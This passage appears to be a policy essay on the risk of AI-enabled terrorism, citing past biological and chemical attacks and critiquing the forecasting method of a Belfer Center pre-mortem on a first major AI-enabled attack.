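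Past attacks give some reason to choose a low number. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. In 1995 it used a chemical weapon instead, killing people on the Tokyo underground. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory. In both cases practical skill seems to have mattered more than access to information, as the laboratory trial also suggests. But neither the cult nor the scientist had AI, so these cases indicate how hard biological attacks were without it, and the concern is that AI is making them easier.

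The argument is strongest as a reason to prepare early. Police changed their methods after learning from knife and vehicle attacks, but waiting to learn from a first attack is far too dangerous when the weapon might kill 100,000 people. This supports spending on testing, safeguards and disease surveillance, but not telling the public that such an attack is likely, which McCallum did not do.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

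Two days after the speech, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work backwards to find out why. This one covers a large cyber, biological or chemical attack, so it excludes ordinary drones and bombs. Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former members of Boko Haram, co-wrote it.

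The paper examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments might contribute to an attack. This division is useful because each group can fix different things. A developer decides what goes into a model and whether to publish its weights, a distributor decides whether to host an altered copy, and governments can make rules for both.

It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first such attack may happen. It describes the predictions as falsifiable, meaning that events could prove them wrong. That is an improvement on most official warnings. For example, no later event could disprove McCallum's statement that unskilled people "may have a capability uplift".

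But predictions about how a first attack will happen are hard to test. Nobody can check them until there is an attack, which might be next year or never, and even then there would be only one case. Nine predictions about one event are also not independent tests. If the attacker turned out to be a lone chemist, several predictions about his skills, equipment and choice of model might all be right or wrong together.

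People would also argue about whether the event counted. An attacker who used a chatbot to translate a manual has used AI, but saying that AI enabled the attack would overstate its role. A forecaster who decides this afterwards can leave out attacks that don't fit the forecast, so "major" and "AI-enabled" need to be defined in advance.

Adding details to a scenario also tends to make it more convincing to readers, even though it makes the scenario less likely. For example, a story might say that a small group used an altered model after a company missed a warning sign. If each of those three details independently had an even chance of being true, the whole story would have only a one in eight chance of being right.

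A scenario is still useful if it leads a company to close a gap in its safeguards, even if no one would ever have exploited that gap. Forecasters could also test their thinking sooner by making predictions about foiled plots, which are far more common than major attacks. For example, they might predict what share of people charged over chemical or biological plots in the next three years will have used an open-weight model, and at least some of the answers would come out in court.
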